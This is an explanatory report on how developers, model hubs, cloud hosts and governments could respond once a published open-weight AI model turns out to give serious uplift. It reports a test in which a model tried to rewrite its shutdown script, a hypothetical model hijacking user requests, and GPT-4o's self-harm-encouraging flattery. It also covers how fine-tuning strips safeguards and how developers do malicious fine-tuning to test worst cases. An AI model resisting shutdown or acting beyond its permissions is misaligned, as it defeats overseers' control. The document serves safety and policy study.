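# Planned and improvised responses to harmful open-weight AI models

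## Open weights and the stages of incident response

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. The largest models have trillions of them. Once people have copies, nobody can recall them. If such a model turned out, months after publication, to be a real help to somebody planning a large-scale attack, then developers, governments and the websites that distribute models would either follow a plan or improvise. A plan can fail because nobody has the power to carry it out, or because people carry it out in full without much reducing the danger.

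### Published weights and hosted access

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that open-weight models are usually less open than the label "open source", which people often give them, suggests. Many developers withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are what people need to run and change a model.

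The main alternative is hosted access, in which the model stays on the host's servers and users send it requests over the internet. The host can watch for abuse, limit or ban particular users, and switch the model off. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum from fully closed to fully open systems, with hosted access in between, and identifies the publication of the weights as the critical boundary.

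The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. While the weights were still pending, two government bodies that test advanced models, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the model's hacking ability for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot then published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. After that, Moonshot could no longer withdraw Kimi K3 altogether, only its own service.

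In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. When the paper was written, that model had over three million downloads a month, and OpenAI had no way to reverse the release. Governments face the same constraint with open weights. Both models that the US government forced off the market in June 2026 were closed.

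A downloaded model also lacks dependable safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs, such as filters that screen requests and answers, and whoever runs the model can leave them out. Others are trained into the weights, most importantly the tendency to refuse dangerous requests. But anyone who holds the weights can train the model further, which can undo these safeguards, sometimes by accident and with harmless data. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make them difficult to remove. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is more durable, but the developer has to do it before training, so it can't help with a model already in circulation.

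Most users have neither the skill nor the motive to do any of this, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges, but they may not need the skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Modified copies of a model are called derivatives. Many are innocent adaptations to a language or a trade, but Casper and colleagues also count thousands of text models altered specifically to disable safeguards.

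### Serious uplift, and why it can surface late

In AI safety research, "uplift" is an increase in what a person can do because of access to AI. The term covers both good and bad uses (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, 2026). "Serious uplift" is the narrower case in which a model makes a person substantially more able to cause large-scale harm than other available tools would.

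The comparison with other tools carries most of the weight in that definition. Some company policies contain a version of it, and one that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn the comparison into a ratio:

U = HAI / H

HAI is how well people perform a task with the model, and H is how well they perform it with only ordinary resources such as search engines and documentation. If a group without the model completes 2 steps of a 20-step task on average and a group with it completes 10, U is 5. If nobody can do the task without the model, H is zero and the ratio goes to infinity, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny.

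The ratio is easy to read but hides the starting point. A rise from 1 success in 100 attempts to 5 in 100 gives the same U as a rise from 1 in 5 to certainty. There is also no agreed value at which uplift becomes serious, and Tse and colleagues observe that nobody has yet articulated risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. The baseline changes, too, as other models become public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on questions about the practical know-how behind biological risks. The same paper reports that DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, both already public, performed comparably, so the new model added little relative to them.

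A developer can release a model in good faith and still learn of serious uplift months later, partly because good testing is slow. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that large trials with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models arrive from week to week. Official testing also often comes after release. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, includes download figures from a month after the weights came out. Tests may also understate what a model can do. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, cautions that its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, because the testers made no special effort to draw out their best performance, as an attacker might well do.

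The model may also change. Later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) can add abilities as well as remove refusals, and better software around a model can get more out of the same weights. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test what a well-resourced group could get a model to do, rather than what it does as released. This is sensible advice, although developers testing a model before release can only guess at techniques that other people have yet to invent.

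Özcan and colleagues warn that people may realise a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after somebody has misused it. A company hosting a model would have logs to search for early signs of misuse, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot see how private copies are used. A different kind of misuse has already occurred. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

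Defenders can watch closed models to learn roughly what open-weight models will soon be able to do, though they can't tell which release will bring those abilities. UK AISI found that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

### The stages, with one invented model

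Computer-security teams have long worked through incidents in a set order. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to describe a four-phase cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, replaced the cycle with six broader functions, on the grounds that incidents now come often and recovery can take weeks or months. The old order is still easier to follow, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses it for AI systems that escape human control. For open-weight models, it helps to treat verification and decision as separate stages, because a response can easily stall at either.

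Take an invented model, Marlin, which a mid-sized company publishes on day 0. By day 90 people have downloaded it two million times and uploaded several hundred derivatives. (Real models vary a great deal here. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had under 5% of the downloads that OpenAI's gpt-oss had at the same age.)

Preparation is whatever the company and everyone else did before day 90. The company may have a response plan, written before any incident, that sets out who will do what if a given danger comes to light, or it may have nothing.

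Detection comes on day 90, when a university group writes to the company's support address. The group has combined Marlin with newer agent software and found that novices using the combination get much further with a stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task than novices with a search engine. The company has no way to notice this by itself. Even a well-run security team might not know what to do with the message, because the definition of an incident that Nelson and colleagues use centres on threats to information and computer systems, and so far nobody has broken into anything.

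The next stage is verification, in which somebody has to repeat the result. A full trial would take months and might finish too late, but a quicker test might be wrong. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* excludes this stage from its scope and suggests in a footnote that catastrophic events may often be easier to detect and verify than lesser ones. With Marlin, however, there is only a test score to verify, because no event has occurred.

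If a quick repeat agrees with the first result on day 97, somebody has to decide what to do. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to write down which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down technology, which may be senior leaders where the service is critical. This advice suits an organisation that owns its machines, but thousands of people own copies of Marlin. The company can decide what to do about its own download page, a website about the files it stores, and a cloud firm about its own customers, but none of them can decide for the rest. A public warning also has a drawback, because attackers learn from it which model to look for.

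Containment normally means cutting off the affected system. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists steps an AI provider might take: isolate the servers that run the model, revoke access, freeze fine-tuning, return to an earlier version, restrict what agents may do, or retrain. Almost all of these steps depend on the provider controlling the running model. Companies can stop serving and distributing Marlin, but copies on private machines will keep working.

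In ordinary security work, recovery means restoring damaged systems. Here it would mean moving legitimate users to a safer model and protecting whatever Marlin threatens, for instance by checking orders for synthetic DNA. In the review stage, responders ask why the tests before release missed the problem and how the days after day 90 were spent. Nelson and colleagues recommend sharing many such lessons as soon as they emerge, which seems right when the next model may be weeks away.

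### Who would have to act

Six kinds of actor recur in any account of such a response.

| Actor | What it can act on directly | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its official copy and its own hosted service | Downloaded copies and other people's derivatives |
| Model hub: a website that stores and distributes weights, such as Hugging Face or ModelScope | Files and pages on its own site | Copies on other sites and private machines |
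| Cloud host: a company that runs models for customers or rents them machines | The services and machines it sells | Other hosts and private hardware |
| Uploader of derivatives | The modified copies they have posted | Copies that others have already taken |
| AI safety institute: a government body that tests advanced models, such as UK AISI or CAISI | Its own testing and its advice to officials | The files and the servers |
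| Cyber and biosecurity agencies | Warnings and defences for likely targets | The model itself |

A model's size affects who matters most in the response. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, which limits much of the risk to well-resourced groups. This suggests that cloud hosts have a larger part in responding to incidents with these models. A model small enough to run on a laptop needs no cloud host. Modified copies are harder for the hub to handle because the original model's terms of use do not always carry over when someone uploads one. Tse and colleagues also consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a model to cause harm.

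Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A government elsewhere that discovers a danger may therefore have no authority over the developer, and perhaps no established contact there.

### From a plan to a playbook

A response plan can be two pages of good intentions. The part that people could pick up and follow is the playbook, which Nelson and colleagues describe as a set of actionable steps for a given scenario. Five questions show whether a document contains one:

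- Trigger: what finding or event sets the plan in motion?
- Decision-maker: which named person or office decides?
- Actions: what exactly do people then do?
- Contacts: whom do they call, in which other organisations?
- Rehearsal: has anyone practised it, and is there a record?

Work on AI emergencies repeatedly focuses on similar measures. Gekker and colleagues, who call current responses to AI incidents "fragmented and sometimes improvised", ask for clear roles, defined authority to take disruptive steps, and exercises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends dedicated channels between developers and the authorities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of governance capacity, checks for an emergency plan that covers AI and for exercises with AI scenarios since 2024. It also checks for later reviews and records of recovery.

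The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Its table of zones covers a published model that is later reclassified as red, in which case mitigation "must shift to ecosystem-level responses". This entry provides a trigger and a general direction, but it does not specify who decides or whom to contact, and it does not mention rehearsal. A company that had only this entry on day 90 would still have to work out most of its response.

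In an improvised response, people settle the roles, actions or thresholds only after they have found the danger. Most real cases probably fall somewhere between fully planned and fully improvised. Nelson and colleagues concede that nobody can write detailed procedures for every possible situation, so even a well-rehearsed team will have to improvise at times. People who improvise, in turn, still bring their training and whatever contacts they have. If Marlin's developer had written down only who may take down the download page and whom to call at CAISI, it would still be far from having a full playbook, but it could spend day 91 dealing with the model instead of settling those two questions.

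## What a response can still achieve after the weights are out

Most advice on responding to a dangerous AI model assumes that somebody can still switch the model off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) give a detailed example in *Deployment corrections*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They warn at the start that their framework does not cover open-weight models, for which its restrictions are "largely unenforceable". Going through the framework measure by measure is still useful because it shows what a developer gives up by publishing the weights, and because a few of the measures can still be used in some form.

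### A framework for models the developer controls

A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer places on a model already in use. O'Brien and colleagues think developers will need such corrections because some dangers will surface only after release. Improving a finished model can take much less time than the months needed to build a new one.

The framework has four stages, adapted from the older NIST cycle. In preparation, a company works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting and writes down who has the authority to restrict the model. One sample threshold is evidence that somebody is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. If that threshold is met, the company calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running for a short list of safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to an older model until it has fixed the problem.

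In the second stage, monitoring and analysis, staff keep testing the model, watch its inputs and outputs, and separate real alarms from false ones. During execution, they alert the authorities, judge how severe the incident is and apply the corrections. In recovery and follow-up, they repair and retest the model, or retire it, and find out why nobody caught the problem sooner.

O'Brien and colleagues pay a lot of attention to who may shut down a model. They cite the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker on the line can pull to stop production. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a model begins hijacking other users' requests in the middle of the night. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded only that a hack has occurred, and the chief executive is still asleep. The team leader checks the playbook and shuts the model down without asking anyone, partly because the cause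 is still unknown. The team learns only afterwards that the model was responsible. A company without a playbook might have lost hours looking for someone with the authority to decide.

### The five corrections on a downloaded copy

O'Brien and colleagues sort the corrections into five kinds. All of them work on a hosted model, but they have very little effect on a copy on somebody else's machine.

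| Correction | Examples from the framework | Effect on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block abusive users, or serve only an approved list | None: the developer does not know who holds copies |
| Frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | None: the holder's hardware sets the pace |
| Capability or feature limits | Filter answers, shorten the model's working memory, retrain it to remove an ability | None, unless the holder chooses to install the corrected version |
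| Use-case limits | Forbid high-stakes uses, restrict connections to other software | Only on holders who are willing to comply |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power, destroy the weights, bar its return until an outside review | None: it ends the developer's own service and leaves the copy working |

A Tech Policy Press article explaining the framework (2024) described the ability to use these tools as "minimal or non-existent" once the weights are public. That is right about attackers but slightly too pessimistic about everyone else. A hospital that runs an open-weight model would probably follow a notice to stop using it for a certain purpose, or install a corrected version. Such notices could do real good when the danger is that careful users will cause harm by accident.

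O'Brien and colleagues concede that the usual method of retraining a model, which uses people's judgements of its answers, steers it away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability. This may be good enough for a hosted model, since outsiders can't freely retrain it. But with open weights, a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current tamper-resistant training, according to UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

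*Deployment corrections* includes a scenario in which somebody leaks the weights of a company's model, "OpenModel". People use it to find ways past the filters on a second company's hosted model, which starts giving out dangerous biological information. The second company withdraws its own model completely. It decides against keeping trusted customers connected because OpenModel's users might break into their accounts. Later it obtains a copy of OpenModel and trains its defences against that particular model. Nobody does anything to OpenModel itself, so the response disrupts only the hosted model, which its owner could still control.

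### How much a quick takedown prevents

The most obvious remaining step is to remove the weights from the developer's site and the model hubs. UK AISI judges that stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread, although it cannot undo the release. How much it helps depends on how many people were still going to download the model.

Some assumed numbers make this concrete. Suppose a model will have one million downloads in all, and that each week brings half of the downloads still to come. The share that people have made by day t is then:

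S(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/7)

A takedown on day 1 comes after 9% of the downloads have happened. That share rises to half by day 7, 95% by day 30, and 99% by day 47.

Now suppose somebody finds the danger on day 90, as with Marlin, the invented model from the previous section. About 135 of the million downloads are still to come. A developer with a playbook takes the files down on day 91, when 122 remain. A developer who has to improvise takes until day 111, when 17 remain. Acting 20 days sooner prevents about 105 downloads.

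The same twenty-day delay matters far more at the start. Acting on day 7 instead of day 27 prevents about 431,000 downloads, which is 86% of the half a million still to come on day 7. The later delay also lets through 86% of the remaining downloads, but far fewer remain by then.

Real downloads may not tail off like this. Casper and colleagues give a rate of over three million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, so a twenty-day delay would allow two million downloads. Many of those are probably repeat downloads by the same companies and their automated systems, so the number of new holders would be much smaller. Popularity also differs greatly between models, so a developer would need its own model's download curve to know what a takedown would achieve.

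The formula also leaves out mirrors, which are copies of the weights on other websites that people can look for after the takedown. And the number of downloads is a poor measure of danger if the fear is a single capable attacker, who needs only one copy. If ten groups want the model for an attack and each downloads it independently on the schedule above, a takedown on day 1 has about a 37% chance of coming before any of them has a copy. By day 7 the chance is about one in a thousand.

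Takedowns make more sense against harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud, because many of the people who cause them will use whatever model is easiest to find. A late takedown takes little effort and is probably worth doing anyway. But the downloads it would prevent three months after release can't easily justify a response plan, so the case for planning has to rest mostly on other measures, or on dangers discovered in the first weeks.

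### Hosts, defenders and the next model

Many people use an open-weight model without downloading it, because a company runs it for them. Others run it on rented machines. O'Brien and colleagues discuss these hosts in an appendix, the only part of their paper that offers a response to open-weight models. They note that most large-scale use of AI runs on cloud companies' machines. A cloud company could identify the customer running the dangerous model and shut the model down, much as web hosts shut down the servers of anonymous drug markets.

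This would need preparation. Investigators have to trace an incident to the right cloud company, and the company has to be able to tell which model a customer is running. The authors say both need more work. They also want developers, regulators and cloud companies to write a shared playbook that settles who must inform whom and who decides. Service contracts need an exception for emergencies too, since a host that has guaranteed its customers uptime will be slow to cut them off. All this would be very hard to negotiate in the week after a discovery.

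Even a well-prepared cloud company would catch large users more easily than small ones. One idea in the paper is to check the identity of customers who rent a great deal of computing power, such as new customers who take more than 1,000 chips for three months. That might catch a business that serves a dangerous model to thousands of people. A lone attacker needs much less computing power, and the bill would be too small to stand out. In tests UK AISI published in July 2026, one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models in the comparison.

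Warning the people who protect likely targets can still help, because it does not depend on reaching the copies. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a US developer contact the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency about a hacking danger and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention about a biological one. They also suggest borrowing coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the affected companies privately and gives them time to repair it before it becomes public. Private notice also avoids advertising the model to attackers.

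Speed still matters on day 90, because defenders are racing attackers who already have the model. After programmers publish a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks within that gap, for six releases, at about $1,000 each. So a warning that leads a software maker to publish a fix may briefly make matters worse if the update takes weeks to reach users. Warnings are therefore much more useful to software makers that already know how to ship emergency updates.

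The developer can also hold back its next model. It can decide this alone, and there is no rush unless a release is close, but competitors may publish something similar. In the scenario with the hijacking model, the company asks the whole industry not to release any new model trained with more than 70% of the computing power used for the dangerous one until somebody has designed a suitable test. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such restraint may put a cautious company at a disadvantage while its rivals continue. They add that companies may see little point in restricting their own models if open ones will soon catch up. Without a prior agreement, withholding a successor probably delays the danger only if the developer is well ahead of everyone else.

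Finally, the developer can publish a safer model and hope that people switch. UK AISI describes this as making the harmful one obsolete sooner. Ordinary users and hosting companies tend to move to newer models. Attackers have no reason to, but they might find fewer people maintaining tools for the old one.

The replacement does have to be safer, and a developer's word is not enough to show that it is. In October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had been well behind the best closed models. In one test that CAISI reports, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in in 41 attempts, while the strongest models managed it in 20 on average. UK AISI then tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three simulated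 networks and found that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June (UK AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The new model might have been stronger still without Moonshot's changes, but the tests give no reason to think that anyone who swapped Kimi K3 for it ended up with a weaker hacking tool.

### How UK AISI rates the available techniques

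UK AISI rates eleven techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models, and calls the ratings its technical researchers' best guesses. Some of the techniques are part of the model, some are separate software released alongside it, and some are procedures. The researchers count training data curation and full-access audits among the most important. Curation keeps dangerous material out of the training data. In a full-access audit, testers may modify the model as an attacker would, whereas ordinary testers only send it questions.

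Curation reduces the risk of a release and audits measure that risk, so both are done before publication. Of the eleven options, only withdrawing and replacing a model is mainly a response to a danger found after release. UK AISI does not discuss that option at length.

Responders could also use tracing methods, which identify the model that another was derived from, sometimes through a hidden mark in the weights. A hub that had just removed a model could use them to find its derivatives. UK AISI compares these methods to fingerprints, which a determined person can avoid leaving but investigators still find useful. It expects the main obstacle to be getting hubs to build them in, which again has to happen before an incident.

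The evidence for data curation is good but uneven. In a study by UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, removing harmful data before training was over ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, without significantly reducing performance. Casper and colleagues report that several teams have used this method to greatly reduce models' knowledge of biological risks, while one attempt with gpt-oss did not work. They consider it an open question whether the method can limit hacking, where attackers and defenders rely on much of the same knowledge.

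The most durable fix has to be made near the beginning of training, so a developer that wants to use it in a replacement for a dangerous model has to build that replacement almost from scratch. Marlin's developer could not start on day 97 and finish in time to matter, so it would need to have a replacement in progress already.

UK AISI also recommends releasing a model in stages. Moonshot did a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it offered as a hosted service in October before publishing the weights in November. Until the weights were published, all five corrections in *Deployment corrections* were still available, so finding a danger then would have been far more useful than finding it a month later. Some developers decide whether to publish weights based on what they learn beforehand.

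### The warning time before open models catch up

Defenders can also prepare before a dangerous open-weight model exists. UK AISI treats the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as time for this preparation. In July 2026, it estimated the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10.

The two ends of the newer range come from different tests. One was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from problems a technically minded beginner could solve to problems for people with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well on these as the best closed models of February, a lag of 4 months. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025, a lag of nearly 7 months.

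UK AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it had only a few networks to test on, and those networks had no active defenders. It is also unclear why a model gets stuck in such a test. It may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may lose track of a long plan.

In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. In July, UK AISI would not predict whether open models would follow. By December, at least one open model had reached the level of the best closed models in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on new networks with stronger security than the earlier ones, though neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched about four months after June, and its weights were published about five months after June. UK AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly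 held". Even if the gap stays the same, the models anyone can download become more dangerous as closed models improve.

Other estimates for hacking are close to this. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index of cyber tests and found a lag of six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported that Andrew Strait, a senior official at UK AISI, gave a range of five to seven months in June.

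The lag in general ability looks somewhat shorter. Epoch AI put it at four months on average since January 2026. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3 and Amazon Ergo, another open-weight model, 177 days. Only the shorter lag matters to defenders, since an attacker can choose the best model available. UK AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other abilities, so biosecurity agencies can learn little from those results about how much time they have.

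All these figures can only be measured in hindsight. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of o1-preview, a closed model from September 2024. DeepSeek R1 matched its score on one test 4.3 months later. A defender in September 2024 would have wanted to know that number, but nobody could measure it until R1 had caught up. The paper also points out that the first model to pass a given score has often had some luck. If testers run more closed models than open ones, the closed models get more chances to be lucky, so the measured gap is too long and the real warning time may be a little shorter than estimated.

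Even four months is long compared with the time available after a release. In the download example, 99% of downloads happen within 47 days. Much of what a response needs, such as a contact at each hub, an emergency clause in hosting contracts or a faster way to ship security updates, takes more than a few days to arrange but could be done in four months. The natural time to start is when a closed model first shows the ability. Defenders with access to that model can also use it in the meantime to find and fix their own weaknesses, but those without access have to prepare for something they can't yet test.

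## What developers and model hubs have written down

Many AI developers publish a frontier safety policy, a document on how they handle the gravest risks from their most advanced models. Much of what developers have published concerns release gates, the conditions a model must meet before they release its weights. Even a company with strict release gates can lack a plan for a model found to be dangerous after release. A frontier safety policy would be a natural place to set out who decides what to do in that case and whom to contact.

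METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with frontier AI safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not the French company Mistral or any Chinese developer. It is already out of date because it omits the frameworks that DeepSeek and Z.ai have published. Özcan and colleagues found large differences in safety practice between developers and no common standard for deciding when to publish weights.

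Companies also have good reason to keep an incident plan private, because it may contain names, phone numbers and known weaknesses. So a company that has published no plan may still have one.

### DeepSeek's release gate

On December 3, 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on large-scale risks. The journalist Cheng (程, 2026) describes it in detail in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. By the next day DeepSeek had taken the document off its website, as the news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), although readers had saved copies. The text may therefore not be final.

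DeepSeek offers models as a hosted service and as downloadable weights, and the policy requires separate approval for each form of release. The company assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. For each, it places a new model in one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models.

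| Tier | The new model's ability in that risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, risk-reducing measures, tests without service-level safeguards, and approval by the ethics committee |
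| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

*China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that DeepSeek requires committee approval at the top tier. At L2, DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in stages, and it prefers protective measures that keep working after release.

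Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a set of hacking tests and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model would be in L1 if it scored 55, L2 if it scored 70, and L3 if it scored 85. If the model that scored 55 in hacking also matched the best closed models in biology, the L3 conditions would apply to its release. The areas are rated separately because a model with unremarkable average scores can still be among the most dangerous in one area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that overall benchmark rankings do not determine the tier.

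A red line in this policy is a level of danger that a release must stay below. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which sets five across the four areas. Each describes where people would use the model, who poses the threat, and what ability would make the harm possible. DeepSeek has set no number for the safety margin, which is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after all protective measures. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company relies on expert judgement and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the margin for top-tier models. It requires the teams that test models to be independent of the teams that release them, but outsiders would still have to rely on the company's judgement that the margin is large enough.

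The lower tiers raise a different problem, because their boundaries move whenever another company publishes a stronger model. If a rival released a model that scored 75 on the hacking tests, DeepSeek's unchanged model with a score of 70 would drop from L2 to L1. There is a sound argument for this, since an attacker who can already download the rival's model gains little from a weaker one. Definitions of serious uplift compare a model with the other tools people have for the same reason. But this reasoning holds only if the rival was right to publish. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro despite its strong hacking ability, so DeepSeek could classify a model slightly weaker at hacking as L1. The policy does require assessors to record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, which might catch a series of releases that each add only a little risk.

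OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* fixes one of its baselines at 2021. Its middle tier for chemical and biological threats measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available that year. That baseline can't rise as other companies publish models, but it becomes a poorer guide each year to what an attacker would gain from a model.

### What removing the filters reveals

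DeepSeek's rule on testing without service-level safeguards addresses a weakness in ordinary evaluations, because people who download the weights do not get the filters that run on the company's servers.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published its assessment on November 25. In one test, ChinaTechNews reports, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. A release committee that saw only the second figure would underestimate the downloaded model's rate by a factor of more than three.

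Still, an attacker can take a model without its filters and train it further. OpenAI tested for this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this method malicious fine-tuning. A developer tries to make its own model as dangerous as possible, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss in biology and hacking. For biology, its researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts a task and learns from its score. The model could browse the web while it worked. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. In these challenges, the model worked as an agent that could write and run code.

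Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" in both fields on its scale of dangerous capabilities. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

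This test was probably the best use OpenAI could make of the time before release. It knew it could not restrict the model later, so it tried to find out how dangerous the model could become. It also had more skill and computing power than almost any attacker, which makes the result more reassuring than a test of the model as released. If DeepSeek's testers only remove the filters, their test is much weaker.

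But "worst" overstates the result, since the experiment covered only two fields and the training methods of mid-2025. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on them, because training techniques and the software around models keep improving. By that standard, the gpt-oss result is a lower bound too, though a high one. OpenAI used the test in 2025 to decide whether to release the model. A developer could also repeat it every few months with newer techniques, and a bad result would then be a clear trigger for a response.

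### If DeepSeek finds the danger later

DeepSeek's policy contains some provisions for after a model's release. According to Cheng, the company undertakes to follow public reports and research about its published models and to accept reports of problems through a published contact channel. Its ethics committee receives reports of major incidents. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as security, law and product, and can invite outside experts.

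Guancha adds that DeepSeek will keep evaluating its models during training, deployment and major updates. If safety results fall short or fluctuate unusually, staff will look for the cause and change the training data, training method or detection systems. These fixes make sense for a hosted model or the next version, but they don't change copies already downloaded.

If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, the policy also allows it to pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to Ifeng Tech's (凤凰网科技) *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). All three are steps to take before the weights are released.

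If DeepSeek had made Marlin, the invented model whose danger a university group discovers on day 90, the group would have an address to write to. Its message could reach a committee that includes lawyers and security staff, which is better than a general support inbox. The committee would then have to improvise a good deal. The published accounts mention no finding that would oblige it to take the weights down, nobody with the authority to do so overnight, and no list of hubs or cloud companies to call.

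The tiers also wouldn't help much on day 90, because they compare a model with the strongest open-weight model, and a model DeepSeek has already published may itself be the strongest. The red lines could still work, because they describe dangers rather than rankings. DeepSeek could create a usable trigger with very little effort by writing down that any published model found to cross a red line must go to the committee within a day.

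DeepSeek also counts its licence and terms of use among its protective measures for open weights, and Cheng reports that these terms are supposed to cover all the harms in the policy. But it releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which places no limits on what people use them for. A stricter licence might influence companies that have lawyers, but it probably wouldn't stop anyone planning an attack.

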